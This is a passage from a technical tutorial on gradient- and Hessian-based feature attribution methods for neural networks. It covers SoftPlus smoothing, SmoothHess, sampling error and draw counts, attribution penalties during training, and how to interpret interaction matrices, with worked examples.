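2. Replace every ReLU in the copy with SoftPlus, including any that the code calls as functions rather than as layers. Set b explicitly, because the default in PyTorch is 1, which is often too smooth.
3. Look for other piecewise linear operations. Max pooling hides interactions in the same way, and since max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v), SoftPlus can smooth it too.
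4. Compare the outputs of the two networks on the explained input and on the background. Compare the logits and not just the predicted classes.
5. Compute EG for both networks with the same draws, and compare the scores.
6. Compute EH on the copy, then repeat the calculation with b twice as large. If the off-diagonal entries change a lot, b is too small or there are too few draws.

A completeness check on the EH scores must use the copy's outputs, not the original network's. Anyone reporting the scores should give b and the differences found in steps 4 and 5.

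Networks with GELU, tanh or sigmoid activations don't need them replaced. Janizek and colleagues applied IH directly to DistilBERT, which uses GELU. Anyone who has not yet trained their network can avoid the problem by choosing one of these activations.

Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) still use this swap in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*. They switch to SoftPlus while they compute derivatives, restore ReLU afterwards, and warn that predictions may shift slightly while SoftPlus is in place. They tested this on synthetic loan data with one built-in interaction. In a network that explained 99% of the variance, the average size of the Hessian entries was high only for the interacting pair. In a smaller network that explained 25%, the pattern was muddled, as one would expect from a model that had not learned the interaction.

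### Choosing the sharpness

The table shows how b affects the two-input example. It gives the exact scores after the swap, with the same baseline and input as before. The last column is the share of the path on which the curvature is at least half its peak.

| b | Output at (1, 1) | IG score of x₁ | IH score of x₁ with x₂ | Share of path with strong curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 100% |
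| 5 | 1.001 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 35% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 0.169 | 18% |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 0.173 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.18% |

With b = 1, the interaction score is only a third of its correct value. The smoothed function is nearly linear over the whole path, so the scores describe a different model. In this example, the error shows up in the output but not in the feature attributions, which symmetry keeps at 0.5 for every b. Only the doubling test in step 6 checks the interactions themselves.

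A very large b makes the sampled score unreliable, even though the exact score is correct, because almost all the curvature lies in a very short part of the path. With b = 1,000, there is a 78% chance that none of 200 draws lands in that part, in which case the EH estimate usually shows almost no interaction. A single draw where the curvature peaks would add about 0.6 to the average, more than three times the true score.

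*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence, from measurements at large b, that replacing ReLU with SoftPlus barely changes a network's outputs and attributions. Janizek and colleagues cite it for a proof of this, but its theorems only limit how fast explanations can change and link SoftPlus to added noise. Dombrowski and colleagues needed second derivatives to search for tiny changes to an image that alter its explanation but not its classification. For most networks, they raised b from 10 to 100 during the search. For DenseNet-121 they had to use 30 to 300, because at smaller values the SoftPlus explanations did not resemble those of the ReLU network.

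They also recommend a b of around 1, but to protect explanations against manipulated images. Smoothing this strong works because it changes the explanations, so it would be a poor default for someone who wants to know which interactions the original network contains.

No value of b suits every network. *SmoothHess* includes a search over more than a hundred values of b for the one whose gradient and Hessian best predicted a network's output near an input. For a five-layer network on handwritten digits (MNIST), the best b was 400 within a radius of 0.25 and 95 within a radius of 1. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on small colour photographs (CIFAR10), the best values were 11.5 and 3.5. These values suit local predictions and may not suit EH, which works along whole paths, but they show how much the best b depends on the network and the radius.

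The effect of the sharpness b depends on the size of the numbers entering each unit. Doubling the weights and the constant that go into a ReLU unit, and halving the weights that come out, leaves the network's function unchanged. Once the ReLU is replaced with a smooth function, the same rescaling doubles the unit's effective sharpness. Two ReLU networks that compute identical outputs can therefore get different EH matrices at the same b, though the difference shrinks as b grows. This means EH loses the implementation invariance it has for smooth networks when it is applied to ReLU networks in this way.

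A reasonable approach is to start near b = 10, inspect the typical inputs to the units, and double b until the outputs and interactions stabilize. If the interactions become erratic before then, the calculation needs more draws.

### How smoothing affects the number of grid points

Smoothing also makes the integrals easier to compute. Janizek and colleagues prove that, for a single SoftPlus unit applied to a weighted sum of d features, the number of grid points IH needs for an error of at most ε grows at most in proportion to d·b²/ε. Halving b would cut this bound to a quarter.

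The proof places the exact integral between a lower and an upper sum over a regular grid of α and β, so the difference between the sums limits the error. This works only if the second derivative only rises or only falls along the path. The proof meets this condition by using a zero baseline and a unit with no added constant, so that the path starts at the peak of the curvature. The two-input example does not meet it, because its constant of −1 puts the peak in the middle of the path. The bound also treats the weights and the length of the path as fixed, and it applies to one entry of the matrix. The error in the sum of all the entries can be d² times as large.

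The printed proof has a mistake in the error bound. Its factor of (2k − 1)/k, where k is the number of grid values, does not shrink as the grid becomes finer. With k values each for α and β, the factor should be (2k − 1)/k². The bound then holds with k as the number of values per side, so the full grid has k² points.

The bound's b² growth is also faster than necessary. It comes from the steepest slope of SoftPlus's second derivative, which is proportional to b². But the second derivative always lies between 0 and b/4, so it can change by at most b/4 along the path. Using this limit in the same argument gives growth proportional to b. The theorem also concerns regular grids, whereas EH uses random draws, whose error behaves differently.

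Janizek and colleagues checked the effect in deeper networks, with 5 and 10 hidden layers of 50 units each. They gave the networks random weights, drew ten inputs with 100 random features each, and computed IH with up to 200 points for b = 1, 5, 10 and 20. As the number of points grew, the completeness gap closed faster for smaller b in both networks, and the effect was stronger in the deeper one.

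These tests support the claim about computation. They do not help with choosing b, because each gap is measured between the scores and the smoothed network's output, which may be far from the original network's output. The networks were also untrained, and training can produce much sharper changes in output than random weights do.

### Smoothing the whole function with noise

SoftPlus smooths each unit separately, and the combined effect on a deep network is hard to predict. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single unit without a bias term, replacing ReLU with SoftPlus is equivalent to averaging the ReLU unit's slope over random noise in its input that has a standard deviation of about 1.8/b. This equivalence does not extend to deeper networks.

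*SmoothHess* applies the noise to the network's input instead. It defines a smoothed function, the average of f(x + δ) over Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ, and takes the Hessian of that function. This Hessian exists even though averaging the Hessians of f would give zero. An extension of a result called Stein's lemma expresses it through gradients alone:

Hᵢⱼ = E[ δᵢ × ∂f/∂xⱼ(x + δ) ] / σ²

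The formula measures how the slope in feature j tends to change when the noise raises feature i. If the slope is usually higher when δᵢ is positive, the two features interact positively. To estimate the formula, one draws many noise vectors, computes one gradient for each, and averages the products of noise and gradient. Averaging the resulting matrix with its transpose makes it symmetric. The published pseudocode adds the transpose without dividing by two, so copying it doubles every entry. Using each noise vector together with its negative can speed up convergence.

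The method uses only the network's outputs and gradients, so it needs no change to the activations and gives the same result for any two networks that compute the same function. The user still has to choose σ, but it is easy to interpret as the size of the neighbourhood, in the units of the input.

In one experiment, a ReLU network learned the function K·x₁·x₂, with K = 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants, so the average interaction around the origin is 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 except at the smallest noise levels. The SoftPlus Hessian was almost never close to 2.5, whatever the value of b, because smoothing inside the network weights the quadrants unevenly.

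A larger experiment tested how well each method's gradient and Hessian predicted a class logit at random points within a given radius of an image. The table shows the mean squared errors:

| Network and data | Radius | SoftPlus | SmoothHess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 0.0000012 | 0.00000096 |
| Five layers, MNIST | 1 | 0.000081 | 0.000067 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 0.25 | 0.0021 | 0.00098 |
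| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR10 | 0.25 | 0.00037 | 0.00013 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR10 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.0069 |

SmoothHess had the lower error in every case, even though the main experiments tried only three values of σ and more than a hundred values of b. Its error was modestly lower on the simple network and at most half as large on the convolutional ones. However, the test favours a method that averages over a ball around the image, because it measures errors in such a ball.

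Unlike EH, SmoothHess describes the function near the explained input and uses no baseline. For f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the SmoothHess interaction between x₁ and x₂ is practically zero with σ = 0.1, because the noise almost never reaches the kink, and 0.21 with σ = 0.5. The entries of SmoothHess also do not sum to any difference in output.

The two methods could be combined. In each EH draw, one would add noise δ to the point p, compute the gradient there, and use δᵢ/σ² times the slope in feature j in place of the second derivative. On average this gives the EH scores of the noise-smoothed network, with one gradient per draw instead of d Hessian-vector products. However, a small σ makes the individual contributions very large, so the average needs many more draws. The experiments in *SmoothHess* cover only the local version.

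Even the local version needs a lot of computation and memory when there are many features. The theoretical bound on the number of noise vectors grows roughly in proportion to d and to the inverse square of the allowed error. Each noise vector also requires updating all d² entries, so using only gradients does not solve the memory problem.

### Large image classifiers and language models

Recent work on large models uses second derivatives sparingly. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of pixels that interact in ImageNet classifiers such as VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. It starts from a pixel with a high IG score and computes that pixel's second derivatives with the other pixels, which requires only one row of the Hessian at a time. Pixels whose second derivatives exceed a threshold are merged into a group. The method then scores the groups with gradients along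 a path instead of the Hessian, because the Hessian at the input can vanish where the output is saturated.

Mehrotra and colleagues report that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns in these networks, so they chose another smooth substitute for ReLU. The formula they printed cannot replace ReLU, because it levels off at 1 for large inputs and jumps from 1 to 0 at zero. It resembles an approximation to ReLU's slope instead. The noise they saw with SoftPlus is still a reason to try several values of b on image models before trusting interactions between individual pixels.

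Many current language models use smooth activations, so the main obstacle for them is the amount of computation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5. It considers the full Hessian over all embedding coordinates infeasible and estimates one number per token instead. For each token, it multiplies the Hessian by random vectors that are non-zero only in that token's coordinates, and averages the size of the result within the same coordinates. The number measures how curved the output is in that token's embedding and contains no information about pairs of tokens.

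They then combine this curvature with attention weights and with the effect of masking the token. On a test of whether the scores fall on the relevant part of a text, they report 4.25 to 5.10 for the four models, ahead of every other method. But they define the test result as the share of the score on the relevant part minus the share on the irrelevant part, which cannot exceed 1 for non-negative scores like theirs. The figures are therefore hard to interpret, and they do not show how much the second derivatives contribute.

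## How many samples are needed

Expected Gradients (EG) and Expected Hessians (EH) are averages over random draws, so two runs with different random seeds give different scores. Most published results use between 100 and 300 draws per explained input. Whether that is enough depends on the model, the background, and how small a difference in scores the reader cares about.

### Counts in published work

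Erion and colleagues tested how many draws EG needs for its scores to settle, using the 60-feature synthetic data from their benchmark. They scored all 1,000 examples with 1,000 draws each and measured how far, on average, scores from runs with fewer draws differed from these. The scores had settled by 100 to 200 draws, so the benchmark used 200.

This dataset is an easy case because the outcome is a linear function of the features. A network that fits it well has almost the same slope everywhere, so the position on the path hardly matters. For an exactly linear model and a feature with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error after 200 draws is 7% of the feature's coefficient. The test also averages over 60,000 scores, so some individual scores may have had much larger errors.

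Janizek and colleagues report that fewer than 300 draws were generally enough for Expected Hessians and that about 50 often sufficed, though larger models and inputs with more features needed more. They judged this only by whether the matrix approximately satisfied completeness, and they don't say how large a gap they accepted.

| Task | Method | Draws or path points per input |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic benchmark, 60 features | EG | 200 |
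| Maps for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images | EG | 100 |
| Maps for ImageNet photographs | EG | 200 |
| Heart disease, 13 features | EG and EH | 200 |
| Pulsar detection, 8 features | EG and EH | 200 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | Integrated Hessians | 256 |
| Drug pairs, 1,235 features | Integrated Hessians | more than 256 |

Janizek and colleagues thought 200 samples was probably more than they needed for the heart disease and pulsar data. The last two rows use only one baseline, so the number is how many points were used on a single path. The 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for integrated gradients (IG) are also points on a single path. EG with 200 draws needs as many gradients as IG with 200 steps, but its draws have to cover the background as well as the path.

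### How fast the error falls

Let V be the variance of one draw's contribution to a score, meaning the contribution's average squared distance from the exact score. The mean of k independent draws has variance V/k, so its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(V/k). Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

The number of features does not appear in this formula. But when a model has many features, each score is usually a smaller part of the total, so an error of a given size is larger relative to the score.

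The eight-point example with f = x₁·x₂ and the input (2, 1) is simple enough to calculate V exactly. The exact EG score of each feature is 0.75. A draw with baseline x′ and position α contributes (2 − x′₁) times the value of x₂ at that position to the score of x₁:

| Baseline | Copies | Contribution to x₁ | Average over α | Variance over α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 3 | 6α − 3 | 0 | 3 |
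| (1, −1) | 1 | 2α − 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The noise has two sources. The average contribution differs between baselines, with a variance of 0.9375 over the eight points. The contribution also varies along each path, with an average variance of 1.167. These add up to V = 2.104, and x₂ happens to have the same V.

At 200 draws, the standard error is 0.103, or 14% of the score. Reducing it to 5% of the score takes about 1,500 draws, and to 1% about 37,000. Two hundred draws are enough to show that both features raise the output, but not to distinguish a score of 0.75 from one of 0.80.

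IG has a smaller error for the same number of gradients because it can space its points evenly along one path. For the baseline (−1, −1), the exact score of x₁ is 0. Fifty evenly spaced points give 0.06 if each lies at the end of its step, and exactly 0 if each lies in the middle. Fifty random points give an estimate with a standard error of 0.24.

In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) study a variant of IG that draws its baselines at random from the line between the original baseline and the input, and prove that this variant equals a weighted form of IG. A sum over m evenly spaced points can therefore replace the random draws, so for smooth models the error falls in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. EG cannot use this shortcut in full, because its baselines come from a dataset and do not lie on one line.

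### One position per baseline

Someone who computes 200 gradients could use 200 baselines with one position each, or 20 baselines with ten positions each. When the positions are random, one position per baseline is best.

To prove this, let B be the variance between baselines and W the average variance along a path, so that V = B + W. Suppose the budget is k gradients, with m positions on each of k/m baselines. Averaging over the m positions on one path leaves a variance of B + W/m. Averaging over k/m independent baselines divides this by k/m:

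Variance = (m/k) × (B + W/m) = (mB + W)/k

The path's share, W/k, is the same for every m, because the total number of positions is always k. The baselines' share grows with m, because fewer baselines fit into the budget. The variance is therefore smallest at m = 1, unless B is zero, in which case m makes no difference. With 200 gradients, the example gives these standard errors for the score of x₁:

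| Positions per baseline | Number of baselines | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.230 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.490 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.971 |

Computing IG accurately from a few baselines and averaging the results is therefore a poor way to compute EG, because it estimates the integral along each path precisely but leaves out most of the background data.

### Better ways to spread the draws

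The proof assumes that the positions and baselines are independent. Choosing them more evenly reduces the error at little or no extra cost. The table compares several schemes for the score of x₁, all with 200 gradients:

| Scheme | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.103 |
| Two positions per baseline, α and 1 − α | 0.097 |
| One position from each of 200 equal intervals, in random order | 0.089 |
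| Each background point 25 times, with random positions | 0.076 |
| Correcting each draw for its own completeness gap | 0.068 |
| Each background point 25 times, with one position from each of 25 equal intervals | 0.003 |

Pairing α with 1 − α helps because when the slope at one position is too low, the slope at the other is often too high. Mei and Lin similarly suggest following each random order of the features with its reverse when estimating Shapley values.

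Dividing the path into equal intervals is the simplest improvement for a large background. One draws a random position from each interval, shuffles the positions, and assigns each baseline a single position, so each baseline still needs only one gradient.

The correction in the fifth row uses the fact that the contributions from one baseline, averaged over the whole path, add up to f(x) − f(x′). A single draw's sum differs from this total by an amount that averages zero, so subtracting a share of the difference from each feature's contribution does not bias the scores. In the example, subtracting half from each feature removes all the noise from sampling α. For other models, the best shares differ between features, and one has to estimate them from separate draws to keep the scores unbiased. If the shares add up to 1, the sum of the scores always matches the average of f(x) − f(x′) over the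 drawn baselines, so that match is no longer evidence of accuracy.

The last scheme is over thirty times as precise as independent draws, but it needs a background small enough to go through many times. Shrinking the background to use this scheme can add more error than it removes. If a user passes the software 100 randomly chosen training examples instead of the whole training set, the scores will differ from those for the full set with a standard error of √(B/100), even with unlimited draws. In the example, B is 0.9375, so this error is 0.097, about as large as the error from 200 independent draws on the full set. The software cannot detect this error because it draws only from the 100 examples. It is better to pass the full training set, or at least more examples than there will be draws.

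### Draws for Expected Hessians

Each EH draw multiplies two uniform random numbers to get the position z. For the product function, the draw contributes z(2 − x′₁)(1 − x′₂) to the off-diagonal entry, whose exact value is 0.625. This contribution has a variance of 1.165, so the standard error of the estimate is 0.076 at 200 draws.

Much of this variance comes from the factor z, which is small in most draws and close to 1 in a few. We can remove the factor by visiting positions with a large weight more often. Draw two uniform numbers as before, but use the square root of their product as the position s. Its density is −4s ln s, which is exactly four times the weight −s ln s that the off-diagonal formula gives to position s. Every draw then gets the same weight, ¼:

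Contribution = ¼ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ( x′ + s(x − x′) )

The average is unchanged, but the variance falls from 1.165 to 0.484, so the same precision takes 2.4 times fewer Hessians. All the remaining variance comes from the baselines, because the second derivative of this function is constant. The new scheme can do worse when most of the curvature lies in the first quarter of the path, because it samples that part less often.

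The square-root draws don't suit the first-derivative term in the diagonal entries. That term would need a weight of 1/(4s), which is enormous near the baseline, and the estimate's variance is infinite unless the gradient vanishes there. One can compute this term with ordinary draws of z instead, which requires one extra gradient per draw, much less computation than a Hessian.

| Score | Exact value | Variance of one draw | Standard error, 50 draws | Standard error, 200 draws |
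|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ with x₂, ordinary draws | 0.625 | 1.165 | 0.153 | 0.076 |
| x₁ with x₂, square-root draws | 0.625 | 0.484 | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| x₁ with itself, ordinary draws | 0.125 | 3.040 | 0.247 | 0.123 |
| x₂ with itself, ordinary draws | 0.125 | 1.540 | 0.175 | 0.088 |

The diagonal entries are much harder to estimate here. After 200 draws, the standard error for x₁ with itself is as large as the score, so a run could easily get the sign wrong. With 50 draws, which Janizek and colleagues often found sufficient, even the off-diagonal entry has an error of about a quarter of its value.

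Smoother networks need fewer points, as the grid-point theorem for SoftPlus suggests, but smoothing does not reduce the noise that comes from differences between baselines.

### What a small completeness gap can hide

The completeness gap is one number, while EG has d scores and EH has d² entries. If one score is too high and another too low by the same amount, the gap is zero.

Suppose we sample eight baselines from the example and draw (1, 1) six times, (1, −1) once, (−1, 1) once, and (−1, −1) never. Suppose also that we average exactly along each path, so that sampling positions adds no noise.

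| Quantity | Full background | This sample |
|---|---|---|
| EG score of x₁ | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| EG score of x₂ | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| EH score of x₁ with x₂ | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| Sum of the EG scores | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum of the EH matrix | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In this sample, the score of x₁ is three times that of x₂ and the interaction is a tenth of its correct value, yet the gap is zero. The output is the same at the baselines (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so swapping them doesn't change the total. But IG gives all the credit to x₁ from (1, 1) and to x₂ from (−1, −1).

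A sample this lopsided is unlikely, but smaller imbalances have the same effect. In this example, a random excess of some baselines tends to push the two EG scores in opposite directions, so the errors partly cancel in the sum. Random positions push both scores in the same direction, so those errors add up in the gap. At 200 EG draws, the gap is typically 0.16 in size, larger than the error in either score.

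A large gap is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a small one is weak evidence that the individual scores are right. Janizek and colleagues relied on the gap alone, so their reported EH counts support only limited conclusions. Rescaling the scores until they add up correctly does not make them accurate, and it closes the gap that could have revealed a problem.

### When to stop

The draws themselves provide a better check. Mei and Lin give a standard error for random Shapley estimates and recommend sampling until it falls below a threshold set in advance. The same formula works for independent EG and EH draws. If cᵣ is the contribution of draw r to one score, and c̄ is the mean of all k contributions, then

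Standard error = √( Σᵣ (cᵣ − c̄)² / (k(k − 1)) )

A program only needs to keep a running total of the squared contributions alongside the total it already keeps. For EH, this means storing a second d-by-d matrix. A practical procedure is:

1. Decide how much error is acceptable in the units of the output, such as one percentage point of risk, before looking at the scores.
2. Run about 100 draws and estimate the variance V of each score that matters.
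3. Divide V by the square of the acceptable standard error to get the number of draws. In the example, a standard error of 0.05 takes 2.104/0.0025, or about 840 draws.
4. Run that many draws, and repeat the calculation with several different seeds.
5. Check that the scores and the order of the top features or pairs agree between runs.
6. Compare the sum of the scores with f(x) minus the mean output over the whole background.
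7. Average the runs, and report the number of draws, the seeds and the standard errors.

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist also includes the sampling budget, the seeds and the uncertainty. A fixed seed makes a result repeatable but doesn't show how accurate it is, because every run has the same sampling error.

The more even sampling schemes require repeated runs, because their draws are not independent and the formula does not apply. Repeated runs also help guard against standard errors that are too small by chance. In the example, with Captum's default of five draws, there is a 3% chance that every baseline has x₂ = 1, in which case the score of x₂ and its standard error are both zero.

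The same thing can happen with many more draws if a few positions contribute nearly all of the total. In the earlier SoftPlus example with a sharpness of 1,000, 200 draws will probably miss the curved part of the path. The estimated interaction and its standard error are then usually both close to zero. The completeness gap reveals this failure, because the matrix sums to about 0.3 instead of 1, but it can't replace the standard error as a check.

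Checking whether x₁ scores higher than x₂ requires the standard error of the difference between their scores, which is computed by subtracting the two contributions within each draw. In the example, this standard error is 0.12 at 200 draws. The exact scores are equal, so each feature would come first in about half of the runs, no matter how many draws each run used. Such features are best reported as tied.

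The largest scores in a big EH matrix also tend to be overestimates. With 1,235 features there are about 762,000 pairs, and some rank near the top partly because noise raised their scores. One can instead use one run to choose the pairs and a second run, with new draws, to estimate their scores.

### Penalising attributions during training

Attributions used during training can be much noisier, because later training steps average out much of the noise. Erion and colleagues designed EG for this use. They add a penalty on the attributions to the usual training loss. For images, the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels.

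They used a single draw per image, which adds only one gradient calculation to each training step. The baselines are other images from the same batch, so the program doesn't have to load more data. One pass through the training set still uses tens of thousands of draws in total. An earlier study they cite found that penalising IG made training up to 30 times slower. In their own measurements on images of skin cancer, penalising EG took about as much time and memory as penalising plain gradients, though both were slower than ordinary training.

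Reducing the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the network's weights. Unlike the input Hessian, this second derivative does not vanish in ReLU networks, so they can be trained with the penalty without smoothing.

A single draw gives an unbiased score, but not an unbiased penalty. If φ is the exact score and φ̂ is the mean of k draws, the average of the squared estimate is

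E[φ̂²] = φ² + V/k

A squared penalty on φ̂ therefore also penalises the variance of the draws. For x₁ in the example, φ² is 0.5625, but the average penalty with one draw is 2.667, so nearly four-fifths of it comes from the variance. With 100 draws, the variance adds only 0.021.

Absolute values have the same problem. The exact scores of x₁ and x₂ are equal, so a penalty on the absolute difference between them should be zero. With one draw, the difference is 1 or −1 for six of the eight baselines and 3 or −3 for the other two, so the penalty averages 1.5.

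With one draw, training can lower such a penalty by making the network's slopes smaller or more uniform along the paths, even if the exact scores do not change. This may be useful, since a network with small slopes reacts less to small changes in its input. But it is a different aim from making the EG scores smooth, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. Erion and colleagues divide each image's attribution map by its standard deviation before computing the penalty, so that the network cannot lower it by shrinking all its scores. This division changes the size of the bias but does not remove it in general.

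For a squared penalty, multiplying two independent estimates instead of squaring one corrects the bias, because the average of the product is φ². *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) uses two independent samples in the same way to get unbiased gradients for a loss that contains an average. It also advises using computation for more of these training steps rather than for more draws per step. Absolute values have no equally simple correction, so the remaining option is to use more draws.

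### Results of the training experiments

Erion and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with and without the pixel penalty, five times each. The penalty reduced test accuracy from 0.93 to 0.85 but made the network more robust to random noise in the test images. At high noise levels, it was more than twice as accurate as the network trained without the penalty. Penalising plain gradients did not produce this improvement.

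Those figures come from a strong penalty, chosen to make the attributions as smooth as possible while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. With a limit of 1%, accuracy fell only from 0.930 to 0.925, but robustness improved little, and penalising plain gradients gave a similar improvement. EG therefore had an advantage over gradients only when accuracy fell a lot. On ImageNet, fine-tuning a VGG16 network with the penalty reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 69.9% after one pass through the data, and to 67.4% after another quarter of a pass with a stronger penalty.

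In the other two experiments, the penalties improved predictions. In one, the network predicted how leukaemia cells from 218 patients would respond to 145 drugs. The penalty used ten draws per example and favoured similar average absolute scores for genes that interact in a known biological network. Over ten training runs, the penalised networks predicted the responses in the test set significantly better than ordinary ones (p = 0.002).

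Several controls support the idea that the biological information helped. A randomly rewired gene network, extra training without the penalty, and the same penalty on plain gradients all gave no significant improvement. However, the p-value reflects variation between training runs on one split of the patients, so it does not measure how well the result would hold for other patients.

In the last experiment, the network predicted whether people in a US health survey would be alive ten years later, after training on only 100 of them. The penalty favoured attributions concentrated on a few features. All 100 training examples served as baselines, so each score was far less noisy than with one draw. Over 200 random samples of patients, networks trained with this penalty were more accurate and relied on fewer features than those trained with standard penalties on the weights.

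Both the form of the penalty and the attribution method mattered. The successful version penalised evenly distributed EG scores, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The same penalty on plain gradients did significantly worse, as did a penalty on the total size of the EG scores.

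## Reading the interaction matrix

A matrix of Expected Hessians (EH) scores can be easy to misread even when its sampling errors are tiny. An off-diagonal entry that is clearly not zero is good evidence that two features interact, but its sign can be surprising. A diagonal entry is usually not the effect of one feature on its own, although Janizek and colleagues describe it that way.

### What an off-diagonal entry means

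The entry in row i and column j is the part of feature i's attribution that the method assigns to feature j. It has the same units as the output. If a patient's age has an attribution of 10 percentage points of risk and the entry for age and smoking is 3, smoking accounts for 3 of those 10 points.

The entry in row j and column i is the part of j's attribution that comes from i. Each pair of features has two entries, which are equal for a smooth network. The two entries for age and smoking add up to 6 points of the prediction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report this sum as the pair's score, so their scores are twice those of Janizek and colleagues.

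A positive entry roughly means changing both features together raises the output by more than the sum of the effects of changing each one alone, and a negative entry means it raises the output by less. The sign therefore depends on both the input and the function. For f = x₁·x₂ with a zero baseline, the entry is positive at (3, 4) and (−3, −4) but negative at (3, −4).

The sign of an interaction also doesn't show whether the features raise or lower the output. Suppose two risk factors add 3 points each when alone, but only 4 in total when both are present. Their joint effect is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. If two protective factors subtract 3 points each when alone, but only 4 in total when both are present, their joint effect is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2. In both cases the features overlap, so the second changes the output by only 1 more point when the first is already present.

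An entry near zero does not rule out an interaction, because contributions from different baselines, or from different parts of one path, can cancel. For f = x₁·x₂ and a background whose features are independent and average zero, the EH entry is x₁x₂/4, which is zero whenever either feature has its average value.

### Negation and saturation in film reviews

Janizek and colleagues applied Integrated Hessians (IH), the single-baseline version, to two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They fine-tuned one, the pre-trained language model DistilBERT, on the task and trained the other, a small convolutional network, from scratch. The baseline is the embedding of a text made up only of padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long.

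For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicts a positive review with 98.2% confidence, while the convolutional network predicts a negative one with 97.6% confidence. DistilBERT has a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", as one would hope. The convolutional network has mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

The sizes of the interactions matter as well as their signs. The colour scale runs to about 0.4 for DistilBERT and to 0.0015 for the convolutional network. Unless the two models' outputs have very different scales, the convolutional network has hardly any interactions, so it is more accurate to say that it missed the negation than that it learned the wrong interaction.

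Another example adds negative adjectives one by one, from "a bad movie" to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Each adjective interacts negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interact more and more positively with one another. DistilBERT classifies the shortest phrase as negative with 99.81% confidence and the longest with 99.84%. The total negative credit therefore barely grows as adjectives are added, and each word gets less of it than it would alone. The positive entries reflect this overlap, so they don't mean that "awful" and "horrible" sound better together.

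Classifiers often saturate like this, so overlap is the first explanation to consider for a positive interaction between two negative words or a negative interaction between two risk factors. Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes the flattening caused by the conversion, but a network's logit can saturate too.

These examples show that the scores can match a reader's intuition, but they are a weak test, because the readers already knew what to look for. Some other interactions are harder to explain. In "this is a good script, good dialogue, funny even for adults", "a" and "good" interact negatively. Janizek and colleagues suggest saturation, interactions among more than two words, or a quirk of what the network learned as possible explanations. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these is right.

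### Combining scores over a dataset

Averaging a pair's scores over many inputs can hide an interaction, because positive and negative scores cancel. For example, if f = x₁·x₂ and the background has equal numbers of the points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the EH entry is 0.25 at the first two points and −0.25 at the other two. The average is zero, even though the model consists entirely of an interaction.

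With the earlier eight-point background, where the features are correlated, the average signed score over the background points is 0.25 instead. For this function, that average is half the covariance of the two features, so it depends on the data as much as on the model. Averaging absolute scores keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling and is better for ranking pairs.

A scatter plot keeps more information. Each example is one point, with one feature's value on the horizontal axis, the pair's EH score on the vertical axis, and the other feature's value as the colour. Janizek and colleagues use such plots in both of their published EH cases.

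Butler and colleagues drew graphs for a few individual predictions, with features as nodes and wider lines for stronger interactions. When they explained the valuations of three randomly chosen houses in Taipei, the attributions differed but the graphs were similar, with distance to the metro, number of nearby shops and latitude acting jointly. Three houses are too few to show that this holds across the city.

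### Heart disease

The Cleveland heart disease data contain 13 features for 298 patients, 202 men and 96 women. Janizek and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 238 of the patients to predict coronary artery disease, and it classified 52 of the other 60 correctly. The network used SoftPlus activations, so it needed no smoothing before they computed EH. They used the training set as the background.

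One feature is the number of major blood vessels, from zero to three, that appear to contain calcium on a moving X-ray. More calcified vessels raised the predicted risk, as doctors would expect. EH also showed a negative interaction between this number and being female, meaning that calcium in one vessel pointed to disease less strongly in women than in men.

Such a finding has to come from the whole plot, because the background affects the sign of each patient's score. Suppose that each calcified vessel adds one unit less to a model's output for women than for men. With the proportions in the full dataset, and with sex and calcium independent of each other in the background, the EH scores for sex and vessels would be:

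| Calcified vessels | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −0.39 | 0.19 |

The scores change sign between zero and one vessel because the average patient has 0.67 vessels. Women's scores are about twice as large as men's because 68% of the baselines are men, and a baseline of the patient's own sex contributes nothing. As the number of vessels increases, the scores fall for women and rise for men, which is the reliable evidence of the interaction.

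Janizek and colleagues link the finding to the under-recognition of heart disease in women, and to evidence that women are less likely than men with the same risk factors to have clinically manifest disease. Doctors may be missing disease in women, or calcium may be a weaker sign of disease in women than in men. EH cannot distinguish between these explanations because it describes only what the network learned.

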